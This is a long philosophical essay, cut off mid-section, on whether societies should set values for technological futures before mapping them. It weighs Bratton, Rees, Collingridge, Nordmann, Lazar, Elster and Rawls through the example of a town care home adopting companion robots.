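# Whether Values for the Future Must Be Set Before Its Shape Is Known

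## What it means to set values for an unknown future

Setting values for an unknown future means deciding what that future should be like while its technologies, institutions and habits are still largely unknown. A parliament does this when it passes a climate law for 2050, and so does a founder who writes the charter of a school she hopes will outlive her grandchildren. Each acts on a normative target, a stated view of what the future should be like that people use to guide or judge present choices.

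Philosophers disagree about whether to set values for the future before or after mapping it. Mapping means describing which futures are possible and finding concepts to tell them apart, which somebody has to do before anyone can judge them. Some philosophers want the mapping first because they think people who lack the right concepts will aim at the wrong things. Benjamin Bratton (2025), in *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, holds that technology is currently ahead of the concepts people have for it, and that philosophy's job is to invent new ones. Others want the aims first, because a description of possible futures doesn't establish what people should do, and because an aim that changes with every new description cannot guide action.

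The order of mapping the future and setting targets for it matters because each task affects the other and time is short. The concepts in the map limit which targets people can state, and the targets influence which parts of the map they fill in. Technologies also spread while people are still thinking about them. If a society maps for too long, firms and buyers may have already made the choice, but if it sets targets too early, it may commit itself to a goal whose wording no longer fits the world.

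An imaginary town runs a public home for frail old people, with one carer for every five residents. Then companion robots come on the market that can talk, remember last week's conversation and sit with someone at three in the morning. What should the town have decided about them beforehand?

### Four levels of target

The town's arrangements contain at least four targets, and some depend on facts much more than others. The most basic is a fundamental principle, a moral principle that does not follow from another principle together with facts. In this case it may be that a community must not abandon anyone in old age. Companionship is a value, something people hold to be good and want more of. The public care home is an institution, a way of realising that value under given conditions. The ratio of one carer to five residents is a numerical limit, which lets a manager see exactly when she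 is failing to meet it.

The limit is an applied rule, a norm derived from deeper principles together with facts about circumstances. Anyone explaining why it is five rather than eight will cite facts such as how long it takes to wash and dress someone, how many residents fall at night, and what the town can pay. Robots that lift and watch residents change several of those facts at once. They also make the rule ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether a robot counts as a carer. The institution itself depends on facts too. Towns house frail people together partly because a few carers cannot be in forty houses at once, a constraint that forty robots would not have.

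It is harder to know whether the value, companionship, has been achieved. If a widow tells a robot about her marriage every evening and sleeps better for it, more facts about the robot may not settle whether she has companionship or a good imitation of it.

Asking why someone holds a principle can test whether it is fundamental for them. Suppose someone believes that people should not be abandoned. If she answers "because isolated people suffer," she has derived the principle from another principle about suffering and a fact about isolation, so it isn't fundamental for her. If she answers that abandonment wrongs a person even if that person never notices, it probably is fundamental. The principle would still need interpretation, since it doesn't settle whether a resident cared for only by machines counts as abandoned.

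Some apparent disagreements about fixing values in advance disappear once people say whether they mean general principles or specific rules. A councillor who wants the principle settled for good and a colleague who wants the staffing ratio left open can both get what they want. They do disagree if one of them thinks the decision about companionship must also wait until people have lived with the machines.

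### How firmly a target binds

Some ways of "setting" a target are much more binding than others. The weakest is to adopt a provisional target, which guides the town for now and comes with a stated way of revising it, perhaps a review after two years with residents on the panel. A public commitment is more binding because other people plan their lives around it. Families choose the care home because of it, and carers train for it. The town can still drop the commitment, but it breaks a promise if it does. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can, in practice, reverse a choice of values or institutions any longer.

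Any of the four levels can take any of the three strengths:

| Target | Provisional guidance | Public commitment | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle: abandon nobody | The council tests proposals against it and hears objections | A residents' charter promises it | A constitution puts it beyond amendment |
| Value: companionship | Inspectors rate homes on it for a trial year | The town recruits staff and residents by promising it | A generation grows old knowing only the company of machines |
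| Institution: public care home | The home stays open until the next review | A statute gives every frail resident a place | The town has no other housing, staff or money left for the frail |
| Limit: one carer to five | Managers plan shifts by it and report problems | The carers' union contract contains it | Software that nobody can replace plans every shift by it |

Lock-in can happen without a vote. In the companionship case, nobody decided anything. The town bought a few machines, then a few more, carers left the trade, and after thirty years nobody was left who knew the older way of doing things. Declining to set a target therefore does not guarantee that the options stay open. How fundamental a value is also does not determine how firmly it is fixed. A town can lock in a trivial number by accident, yet act on its deepest principle every day while remaining willing to hear that the principle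 is wrong.

### Senses of "unknown"

In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Philip Brey (2012) calls ignorance of the future the central problem for the ethics of new technology. Ethicists do not know which devices will appear, how people will use them or what the social consequences will be. Brey warns them against speculating idly about issues that will never arise and against using their ignorance as an excuse to say nothing.

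Sometimes nobody can list the possibilities. Brey describes something like this in basic research, when people may know nothing about the devices that will come out of the work. A council that planned for its old people in 1900 almost certainly never considered a talking machine at the bedside, which is different from considering one and underrating its odds.

In other cases, we have a fairly good list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Brey's later stage, development, comes close to this, because engineers have designs but nobody can tell which will gain acceptance or how people will use them. Our council can see that robots might support the carers, replace them, or go unused after the first month, but it has no record of similar cases from which to estimate how likely each outcome is.

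Even with a full list of possible futures and sound odds for each, the council might not know what living in one of them would be like. It could have a reliable forecast that most residents will spend their evenings with a machine and still not know whether those evenings would be lonely. People who have never spent an evening that way can only guess, and people who have done it for ten years may have come to want different things from their evenings.

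These kinds of ignorance affect different targets. A gap in the list is worst for institutions and limits, because their wording names particular things such as "carer" and "home". People can still state a principle without probabilities, but it is hard to know which policy best serves it. Ignorance of what a life would be like affects the value itself, because the council cannot tell whether the thing it wants to protect would be present.

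Still, people are seldom completely ignorant of what a technology will bring. Brey points out that people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, no matter how engineers developed it. By the same reasoning, a machine that talks with people in their bedrooms will pick up private information, whichever company builds it.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Even a perfect map of every possibility, probability and experience would not give the council a reason to prefer one future to another. The classic source for this point is a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume noticed that writers on morals begin with statements about what is and is not, then move without warning to statements about what ought and ought not to be. He wanted them to explain this step, since an "ought" expresses a new relation.

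In the town, the facts might be that the robots never tire, cost a third of a carer's wage and please most residents. These facts do not imply that the town should replace its carers without a premise about what matters, such as that the town should do whatever pleases most residents at the lowest cost. If the premise is instead that the town owes its old people human company, the same facts do not support replacing the carers.

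Hume's point only partly supports those who put aims first. It shows that mapping the future cannot by itself produce a target, but not that the target must be set before the mapping. An argument with one factual and one evaluative premise is equally valid whichever premise the council wrote down first. The council also needs facts to apply its values, since it cannot derive a staffing ratio from "abandon nobody" alone.

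### Paradigm shifts

A paradigm shift is a change in the basic concepts people use to describe a domain, not only in their beliefs about it. The term comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In his account, detailed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists normally solve puzzles inside a framework they take for granted. Troublesome results accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the framework, and eventually a rival replaces it. Before a science has its first shared framework, it goes through a "pre-paradigm" period in which competing schools argue over fundamentals. Bratton borrows this idea when he calls the present moment pre-paradigmatic.

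Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely. K. Brad Wray, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, separates three main uses: a solved problem that serves as a template for others (such as Kepler's elliptical orbit for Mars), a theory, and the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. His example of the word "planet" shows the kind of change that matters for the dispute about values. In Ptolemy's astronomy a planet is a star that wanders among the fixed stars, which excludes the Earth, whereas in Copernicus's it is a satellite of the Sun, which includes it. An astronomer who went over to Copernicus therefore changed the definition of a planet as well as adding the Earth to the list.

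Standards of judgment can change too. Many people in the seventeenth century saw the lack of a mechanism for attraction at a distance as a defect in Newton's theory of gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once his theory had become the model for others, nobody counted the same lack against Coulomb's law of electrical attraction.

Kuhn did not think that everything changes, however. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he names five standards that rival camps share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These standards are imprecise and often conflict. Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's, for example, depended on the task. It needed one circle per planet rather than two to explain the rough pattern of planetary motion, but it saved astronomers no work in computing where a planet would be on a given night.

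The meaning of "companionship" might change as the meaning of "planet" did. Tobias Rees, in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, believes that a change of this kind is already under way. He dates the sharp line between humans and machines to the 1630s, argues that the modern vocabulary of agency, freedom and understanding rests on it, and holds that present AI systems fit on neither side. His interviewer reminds him that many people see AI as just another tool. Kuhn, moreover, was writing about the natural sciences and, as Wray notes, did not find the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. Applying the idea of a paradigm shift to how people understand care or a good life is therefore an analogy, and anyone who draws it still has to show that the concepts have changed.

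### Collingridge's dilemma

The council could wait to set values if facts and concepts will both be clearer later, but in 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard reason to worry about waiting. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but then they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. A shorter version appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) and begins: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

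Controlling a technology late is difficult partly because people have come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Before the first purchase, the council could keep robots out with a single vote, but it would not know whether they make residents withdraw from one another. Ten years later it would know, but by then it would have let half the carers go and be bound by a long contract with the supplier, and some residents would be so attached to their robots that taking them away would itself be cruel.

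Collingridge thought that some control was still possible. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several options open, choosing systems that tolerate error, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. Above all, he favoured decisions that people can still correct. It is easier to change course with many small units than with a few large ones that use specialised and expensive equipment. Following that advice, the town would try robots in one wing and keep training carers. His dilemma concerns harmful effects, so it assumes that people will recognise harm when they see it. In a later version, the technology can also change their values.

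People who try to understand the future before setting aims for it may lose control over it while they learn, but setting aims first means using that control while knowing little. Some people think we must work out what an unfamiliar future could contain, and which concepts to describe it in, before we say what would be good in it. Others think the aims must come first and be stable enough to outlast changes in our understanding. A third group would fix only a procedure for choosing later, or a good intermediate state such as the one William MacAskill calls viatopia in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026).

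## The case for understanding the future before judging it

People who want to map the future before setting aims for it can care about values as much as anyone, but they worry that someone who judges an unfamiliar thing with familiar concepts will judge something else instead. When the council asks whether a companion robot makes a good carer, it has already classed the robot with nurses, and it will judge how well a machine imitates a nurse. The robot may have more in common with a diary that replies, or it may be unlike anything the town has had before. If so, even a careful answer to the council's question won't help much.

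### Technology ahead of its concepts

Bratton cites the history of scientific instruments to support his claim that technology has outrun theory. People build an instrument using some model of the world, then use it to discover that the model is wrong. He adapts a distinction from Stanislaw Lem, the Polish science-fiction writer, between technologies that matter mostly for what people do with them, such as bulldozers, and those that matter mostly for what people learn from them, such as telescopes. Computers matter for both reasons. His main example is climate change, which scientists could not have perceived without satellites, ocean sensors and supercomputer simulations.

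The climate example supports this case well because scientific instruments gave people something new to value. Even a conscientious committee setting goals for humanity in 1850 would hardly have listed a stable global climate. In his lecture *After Alignment*, Bratton (2023) adds that nobody can really anticipate such discoveries. Astronomers did not confirm that other galaxies existed until 1924, and scientists had no precise age for the Earth that they trusted until 1953.

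Bratton therefore wants philosophers to invent concepts by working with a technology, instead of asking what Kant would have thought of driverless cars. His research programme, Antikythera, runs a design studio for this purpose. In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, an interview that marked Antikythera's launch, he says the makers of an ideal project cannot tell beforehand whether its success would be the best thing in the world or the worst. He wants them to leave that question open for as long as they can.

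Bratton's doubts about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, follow from the same view. People who work on alignment usually treat human wishes as fixed and adjust the machine. Bratton thinks people should adjust too, because they may learn things from machines about thinking, life or the planet that give them good reason to change what they want. He warns against "alignment overfitting", borrowing a term from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches old data so closely that it fails on new cases. He still thinks research on ethics and alignment is necessary, but doubts that it can settle where machine intelligence should go in the long run.

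In his later talk, Bratton offers the slot machine as a warning because it does exactly what its user wants. The example is weaker than it looks, since a slot machine satisfies a gambler's momentary wish but defeats wishes he holds more firmly, such as keeping his house. Someone who sets aims first would also condemn it, by appealing to those firmer wishes. The example counts against treating every present wish as a value, which few defenders of stable aims would do.

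Rees uses agency as an example of how the old distinction between humans and machines is breaking down. People used to assume that an agent must be alive and have an inner life. Older AI systems did not challenge this assumption, because they followed rules engineers had written and failed where no rule applied. Deep-learning systems learn patterns from data and handle situations nobody programmed them for. Rees concludes that something can have agency without life or an inner life, at least as people have understood those terms, and he wants to ask whether the same is true of creativity, language and mind.

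Rees also argues that a technology has changed how people understand themselves in the past. He draws on the classicist Bruno Snell, who found no general concept of mind in Homer, only separate words for passion, breath and awareness. The vocabulary of inner life came later, and other scholars have linked its growth to the spread of writing. Rees expects "decades of turmoil" if people keep understanding the new in terms of the old, and he fears strongmen who promise to restore the past. To prevent this, he proposes laboratories where philosophers and engineers work together, modeled on the Bauhaus, the German school whose designers explored what steel, glass and concrete made possible.

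The evidence from Homer suggests that even concepts as basic as "mind" have a history, but it doesn't show that people must suspend judgment while their concepts change. Homer's characters condemn oath-breakers and praise hospitality without any general word for the mind. The argument about agency also depends on how one defines agency. Someone who thinks it requires an inner life can reply that deep-learning systems merely behave like agents. Rees regards this reply as defensive, and compares it to pelicans insisting that only pelicans really fly. But people can hold a correct view for defensive reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that the reply is wrong.

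### Conceptual muddles

James Moor, an American philosopher, made a more modest version of the argument in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Computers let people do things that no existing policy covers, which he called a policy vacuum. Moor thought that people who try to write the missing policy often run into a conceptual muddle they have to clear up first. For example, lawmakers cannot decide how to protect computer programs until they know whether a program is more like an idea, which nobody can own, a text, which an author can own, or a process, which an inventor might patent.

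The town's puzzle over whether a robot counts as a carer under the staffing rule is the kind of muddle Moor described. The council can clear it up quite easily by asking what the rule was for. If the councillors wanted someone to notice when a resident falls, a robot may count, and if they wanted every resident to have a person who knows them, it doesn't. Here an existing value helps them decide how to classify the robot. Moor thought the influence also runs the other way, because people discover what they value by comparing possible policies.

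The muddles Moor describes affect only a few concepts at a time. Lawmakers who are unsure how to think about computer programs can still rely on words like "owner", "harm" and "fair". In the rupture Rees describes, many of those words become unclear at once, and there may be no settled value left to help clarify the others. How much a society should hold back from judging depends a good deal on which of these situations it is in. Moor's muddles are common, whereas the evidence for a general rupture is thinner and comes largely from people who already expect one.

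### The shared argument

Despite these differences, one can reconstruct a common line of reasoning:

1. People can apply a value to a domain only if they have concepts that fit that domain.
2. A radically new technology creates a domain that inherited concepts do not fit.
3. People find concepts that fit by studying the technology, and cannot get them just by stretching the old ones.
4. So until they have studied it, people cannot reliably apply their values to what the technology brings.
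5. People should not commit themselves to judgments that they cannot make reliably.
6. So they should understand the future that a technology opens up before they set targets for it.

The argument depends on the first premise. If people can apply values perfectly well with ill-fitting concepts, philosophers may have interesting work to do on the new technology, but nobody needs to wait for them to finish.

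That premise is too strong as a general claim. Suppose a robot breaks a man's wrist while lifting him out of bed. Everyone in the home knows this is bad because it hurts him, even if no one has decided whether the robot is a carer, an appliance or something else. Now suppose the robot tells the widow that it missed her. Whether it lied depends on whether a machine can miss anyone or mean what it says, and the council may lack the concepts to decide that. The premise is therefore plausible for deception, betrayal and companionship, but not for injury, hunger or theft.

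Even in the hard cases, the council can make conditional judgments, such as that if the robot feels nothing, the supplier must not program it to say it has feelings. People also tend to find out that a concept doesn't fit by applying it and getting a strange result. The council learned that "carer" was unclear by trying to apply the staffing rule to a robot. If it had suspended all judgment until its concepts were in order, it might never have noticed which ones needed work.

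The claim that people should not commit themselves to unreliable judgments ignores the harm that delay can cause. A doctor sometimes has to treat a patient before the diagnosis is clear. A provisional target also requires much less confidence than a permanent one. These objections leave a narrower argument, that people should study the technology before they commit firmly to a value that depends on a disputed category.

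### Treating a possibility as a fact

Ethicists had a chance to try something like this advice in the 2000s, when enthusiasts for nanotechnology (engineering with structures a few millionths of a millimetre across) promised greatly extended lives, machines that read thoughts and an age of abundance. A new field called nanoethics emerged to consider what it would mean if they were right. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected that much of this work relied on a trick of grammar. A writer introduces something that may never happen with "if", then by the second half of the sentence treats it as an approaching fact that requires a response.

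His clearest example concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if people ever became able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. Some enthusiasts shortened this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, which leaves out the question of whether the research could succeed.

A trend line can have the same effect. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces reported that paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, such patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought the extrapolation had no basis, because spelling by concentrating hard on letters need not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

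He made three objections to "if and then" ethics. The first is that its practitioners are credulous, because they accept a forecast from its promoters without checking it. The second is that they waste ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on remote possibilities while real developments go unexamined. The third and deepest is that people today have no sound basis for judging a transformed humanity. They could appeal to a fixed human nature, but history makes that implausible. They could appeal to how things are now, but that standard would no longer apply in the future they imagine. Telling future people what is good for them would be paternalistic, and approving of whatever happens would not be a judgment.

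This last objection affects aims-first and mapping-first philosophers alike. It depends on people changing along with their tools, a process that the legal philosopher John Danaher has proposed as its own field of study. But it proves less than Nordmann needs, because it applies to judgments about which new ways of living would be good, and much less to the conditions that nearly any way of living requires. For example, it is not paternalistic to refuse to leave poisoned wells to our descendants, even if they will have unfamiliar tastes.

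Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first established that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without having to assume a scientific breakthrough. He would replace the question "what will the future bring?" with "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" Anyone can start on the second question today because the promises and research programmes already exist.

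This criticism applies only partly to Bratton and Rees, because they begin with machines that people already use. But in his 2025 talk, Bratton takes up a prediction that human-level AI would arrive around 2027, adds an explosion in the number of AI agents, and imagines 80 billion artificial minds alongside 8 billion human ones. When he then speaks of "the weirdness right in front of us", he includes a scenario with two large assumptions among the things that philosophers are supposed to be looking at.

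One of Nordmann's own examples, however, has become less convincing with time. He criticised Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about future technologies, for asking readers to consider that human-level machine intelligence might arrive within fifty years. Nordmann was right that something isn't likely just because nobody can rule it out. But in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar sees a non-trivial prospect of AI transforming nearly every sector of society within ten years. A philosopher who had followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 and never reconsidered would have been badly prepared, so people have to keep checking whether a future is credible enough to think about.

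### What exploration produces

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, tried to defend the study of distant futures against this criticism by redefining its purpose. In an argument first published in 2010, he accepted that speculative reflection can never count as applied ethics, which is supposed to guide decisions and so needs reasonably good knowledge of their consequences. But he thought speculation has a place, provided that someone examines how much knowledge lies behind it. He called this work "explorative philosophy" and assigned it three tasks: epistemology, hermeneutics and anthropology.

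A robot manufacturer's brochure might promise a council that by 2045 nobody will be lonely in old age. A philosopher doing the epistemological work would separate what engineers can already build from what they expect to build and what the copywriter made up. Hermeneutics, the interpretation of meaning, would involve reading the brochure as evidence about the present and asking, for instance, why it presents loneliness as a shortage of conversation. The anthropological work would examine what the promise assumes about human beings, perhaps that they need attention from others but never need to give any. All this would give the councillors a better idea of what they would be agreeing to, but not a reason to buy or refuse the robots.

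Diane Michelfelder (2011) makes a similar defence in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, drawing on the history of environmental ethics. She argues that speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise neglect, offer new ways to frame an issue and prompt questions that nobody would have asked. These gains are real but hard to measure. Bad speculation can also prompt new questions, so novelty alone doesn't show that an exploration was worth the effort.

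A more testable product is what Lazar calls a "spec sheet" for later philosophers. It lists the assumptions behind present moral and political theories and marks those that very advanced AI would probably undermine, without predicting what society will look like with such AI. Many theories assume, for example, that all moral persons have roughly equal powers and depend on one another, and that each person stays one person. A software agent could copy itself into a thousand agents and later merge them, and a theory built on one person, one vote cannot account for that. Readers can check the list against the theories now and against events later.

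Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, partly agrees with this position. He doesn't object to imagining other worlds, as long as nobody presents them as the future. People can judge an imagined society much as travellers judge a foreign country, asking whether they'd like to live that way and what they might take home. He thinks that once someone labels the same society a "possible future", readers stop asking whether they want it and start preparing for it or trying to prevent it.

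### Interests in the map

Nordmann's remark about labels points to a general objection to mapping the future before judging it, which is that choosing what to put on the map involves values. A map of the town's future drawn by the robot supplier might include response times, falls and cost per resident. One drawn by the carers might include who holds a dying man's hand. Both could be accurate in every detail, but seeing only one would push a councillor toward a particular decision.

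Bratton is a good test of the objection because he deliberately tries to postpone judgment. In one interview, he praises projects that nobody can yet call good or bad. But in the same interview he asks how computation can serve "a viable planetary condition", and he says the present computing infrastructure, which companies built in a rush to make money from advertising and attention, is not the one people want or need. These are judgments about what would be good. They may well be correct, but he made them at the start and used them to decide what to explore.

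His preferred vocabulary isn't neutral either. In the 2025 talk, Bratton describes intelligence as something the planet does, with humans as one stage in its development, and he calls it the happiest news possible that this development does not peak with our species. Someone mainly concerned with what becomes of her grandchildren may find that this description leaves out what she cares about. Bratton openly acknowledges that the choice of words matters, saying that if others adopt his programme's language to define the problem, "even if they disagree with us, we win."

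Money and employment matter here as well. Bratton is a visiting researcher at Google, and Rees is a senior visiting fellow there and the founder of a studio that works with AI. These ties don't refute anything they say. Rees argues that philosophers must work inside the companies to understand the technology, and he has a point, since concepts invented far from the machines may not fit them. But a company that sells AI systems has a stake in whether the public sees them as products, partners or a new stage of planetary evolution, which is a reason to want accounts of the future from people with other employers too.

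Those who defend mapping can fairly answer that a map with interests in it may still be a good map. Chartmakers mark rocks because sailors want to avoid shipwreck, and they can still mark them accurately. But defenders of mapping must also concede that the chartmakers knew what the chart was for before they began. The council likewise needs some idea of what matters to old people before it can tell a useful description of life with robots from a useless one. People therefore cannot strictly follow a rule of understanding first and valuing afterwards. The most they can do is keep the early aims broad, get descriptions from people who disagree, and set specific targets only after reading those descriptions.

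A map of novelties can also draw attention away from ordinary things. Nordmann gives the example of fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock, which was already an old idea when it surprised policymakers. In his account, they missed it because they were focused on the latest research and what it might bring.

### Harm before the map is finished

People may already be getting hurt while philosophers look for the right concepts. Lazar argues that if a technology is likely to do serious harm before anyone can develop remedies, its designers have to reduce the risk in advance, and somebody must anticipate the harm to tell them how. He thinks anticipating harm is most useful when technical progress is fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over which one occurs.

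Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, although he admits that the speed of deployment is disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, point out that research usually takes a long time to become products, which would leave more time to wait and see. Lazar replies that software gets from research to users faster than most technologies. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new method for predicting clicks could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months.

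Lazar's main example of success is the research on discrimination by machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them and argued against deploying systems that nobody could fix. Lazar believes this work is why the harm has so far been smaller than readers of the research might have feared. He doesn't measure how much harm the warnings prevented, and the systems may have done less damage for other reasons. Still, the case is evidence against waiting for new concepts, because the researchers applied an old value, that institutions should not discriminate, to a new technology.

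It is harder to say how ethicists should have divided their time. Nordmann treated ethical concern as scarce, whereas Lazar rejects the idea that attention to future risks must take attention away from present harms, and says that only evidence could show whether it does. Nordmann may be thinking of ethicists' time and Lazar of public concern. An hour an ethicist spends on immortality can't be spent on the toxicity of nanoparticles. Public concern is less limited, since people who start worrying about one risk from a technology often become more alert to others.

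Lazar defends anticipation but warns that people who study future technologies easily slip into technological determinism, by which he means the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects on society just by examining the technology. Writers predicted that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, but Lazar thinks the reality turned out to be much more complicated. They also predicted that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, but by his account research found modest effects at most. He considers a third prediction, that AI-generated content would destroy democracy, premature. All three predictions left out the people who would use the technology, and the laws, habits and businesses around it.

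The mapping position risks this mistake. In his London lecture, Bratton calls himself "something of a technological determinist", if "technology" is defined very broadly, and both he and Rees write as if machines arrive and philosophers then adjust their concepts. If concepts must always follow the technology, it is easy to forget that someone chose how to build it. The council might spend two years working out what companionship with a machine means and never ask the supplier for a machine that encourages residents to visit one another.

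To avoid determinism, Lazar recommends staying within what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, ethicists should identify features of a system that make particular harms or benefits more likely in a given setting and look for ways to change them, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. In the town, a robot that sends every conversation to its manufacturer creates a privacy hazard. The council can see this without a theory of machine companionship and can ban such transfers in the contract.

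He thinks this kind of ethics is probably a bad strategy for futures beyond the horizon, because few rules constrain speculation about them and better evidence will usually make the work redundant. People can disagree about which futures lie beyond the horizon. He suspects that even transformative AI lies within it, since he expects such systems to resemble today's and to arrive in a world much like the present one. Someone who rejects both expectations should conclude, by his test, that ethicists can do little about transformative AI in advance.

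People may not know enough about futures of that kind to judge them. Nordmann thinks they can still keep in mind an image of a better world, one with more welfare and justice, and judge their present actions against it. They don't need to know how to reach that world or whether anyone will.

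## The case for setting durable aims first

Philosophers who put aims first want the council to do more than set the broad early aims that even mapping requires. They want it to work out what matters to old people before the machines arrive, state this openly, and keep to it as the machines spread. Each demand needs its own argument, because a reason to state an aim early may not be a reason to keep it for long.

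### Harm and the human good

R. J. Snell argues in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that anyone who calls a technology harmful or beneficial relies on a "thick" notion of the human good, one with real content about human nature and what a human life is for. People often hope to weigh harms and benefits without committing to such a notion. Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur who founded the Cosmos Institute, proposed a "third way" between fear of AI and enthusiasm for it, with reason as the umpire. Snell objected that an umpire has to know the purpose of the game as well as the physics of a ball in flight.

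Snell draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought ethics used to describe people as they are, people as they could be if they fulfilled their purpose, and how to get from one to the other. Enlightenment philosophers gave up the idea of a human purpose but still wanted moral rules. They could hardly derive those rules from people as they are, since the rules were supposed to improve people.

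The widow who talks to her robot every evening shows why this matters to the council. The robot has done her good if a good old age is one without distress. But if people live well partly by being needed, she may have lost something, because the robot doesn't need her.

Snell chooses the Aristotelian tradition. He admits that many people will find it false or outdated, but says this is no problem for his account because everyone reasons from some standpoint. It is a problem for a council, which has to decide on behalf of Aristotelians, utilitarians and people who have never thought about the matter. People can also recognize many harms without a thick theory. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, follows the economist Amartya Sen in pointing out that people can agree famines are harmful without a complete account of justice.

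Berg suggests that people agree on concrete features of a good society and leave the underlying theory unsettled, much as judges sometimes reach the same verdict while disagreeing about legal theory. Two councillors can write into the town's charter that nobody should die alone, even if one believes it because God made people for each other and the other because dying people suffer less when someone holds their hand. So the council needs some idea of the good before it can call the robots a benefit, but that idea can be partial, and its supporters can hold it for different reasons.

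In this argument, Snell doesn't say when the council has to form this idea. The council could do so after the robots have moved in, unless living with robots would distort its judgment.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes tells himself they were sour anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the story and used it to introduce adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have unconsciously adjusted to fit what they can get. The fox changes his mind about how the grapes taste, whereas Elster was mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they can't get. A Stoic who trains herself to want less is different, because she chooses the change and can explain why.

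Elster used the idea against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies its members' wants. A government could do well on that test by giving people what they want or by making them give up hope of getting it. His example was the Industrial Revolution in Britain. If villagers were content partly because they knew of no alternative, and factory workers were discontented partly because they had begun to hope for more, comparing the two groups' satisfaction wouldn't settle whether industrialisation was good.

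The same could happen in the care home. Suppose that before the robots arrive, 80 of 100 residents say they want to talk with another person every day. Ten years later, with half the carers gone, only 30 of 100 say so, and the supplier announces that residents now prefer machines. They may prefer them for good reasons, or they may have stopped asking for something the home no longer offers. If the council waits until then to ask residents what they want and sets its standard from their answers, the robots will have helped shape the standard used to judge them.

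Starting early is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the council wrote "daily human conversation" into its charter before buying the first robot, but revised the charter every year to match the latest survey. As residents' wishes fell from 80 to 30, the charter would change with them, and by the tenth year it would be much the same as one first written then. To have an independent standard in year ten, the council must keep the one from year one, or at least refuse to change it just because people's wishes have changed.

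Someone could reply that circumstances had shaped the answers to the first survey as much as those to the last. Residents who had never had company at three in the morning may have persuaded themselves long ago that they didn't need it. A standard based on their wishes would undervalue a machine that provides it. Some later residents may also have learned that a machine can be better company than anyone had guessed. A council that held to the first survey would ignore what they learned.

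Elster suggested a way to tell learning from adaptation. Suppose a woman raised in the country prefers country life, then moves to the city and comes to prefer city life. If she moves back and her old preference returns, she was probably adapting to wherever she lived. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something about it. The council could try this by restoring one wing's full number of carers for six months. If residents there started asking for human conversation again, much of the earlier decline in requests was probably resignation. The test is imperfect because habits can be hard to reverse too, and it only works while the town still has carers to bring back.

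The early standard is therefore also biased, but not by the robots. A judge with ordinary prejudices is still a better choice than one who takes money from the defendant. This comparison makes the early standard look somewhat better than it is, since living without robots shaped the first residents' wishes just as living with them shaped the later residents' wishes. The council should write down the standard and its reasons before the change, keep that record, and expect anyone who wants to revise the standard to offer a better reason than that people no longer mind. This argument isn't strong enough to show that the council should keep its first standard forever.

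### Ideal theory and reform

John Rawls, who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought political philosophers should work out what a fully just or good society would be (ideal theory) before turning to the injustice around them (nonideal theory). He argued that until someone has identified the ideal, reformers lack an aim by which to answer their questions. Wiens (2014), who criticises this approach, describes ideals in this role as normative targets that people should try to meet, even if only by small steps.

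Rawls assumed that nearly everyone in his ideal society follows its principles, that conditions are reasonably favourable, and that human psychology is much as we know it. A. John Simmons, who defended Rawls in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), gives a practical reason for the first assumption. If everyone complies, any difference between two imagined societies must come from their principles and not from some people cheating.

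Simmons also explains what the ideal is for. Hendrix (2010) reports in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* that Simmons gives reformers four tests for a policy in an unjust society. It must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work, and it should deal with graver injustices before lesser ones. Simmons interprets "likely to work" very strictly. A policy must be likely to work as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, so relieving one of them isn't enough.

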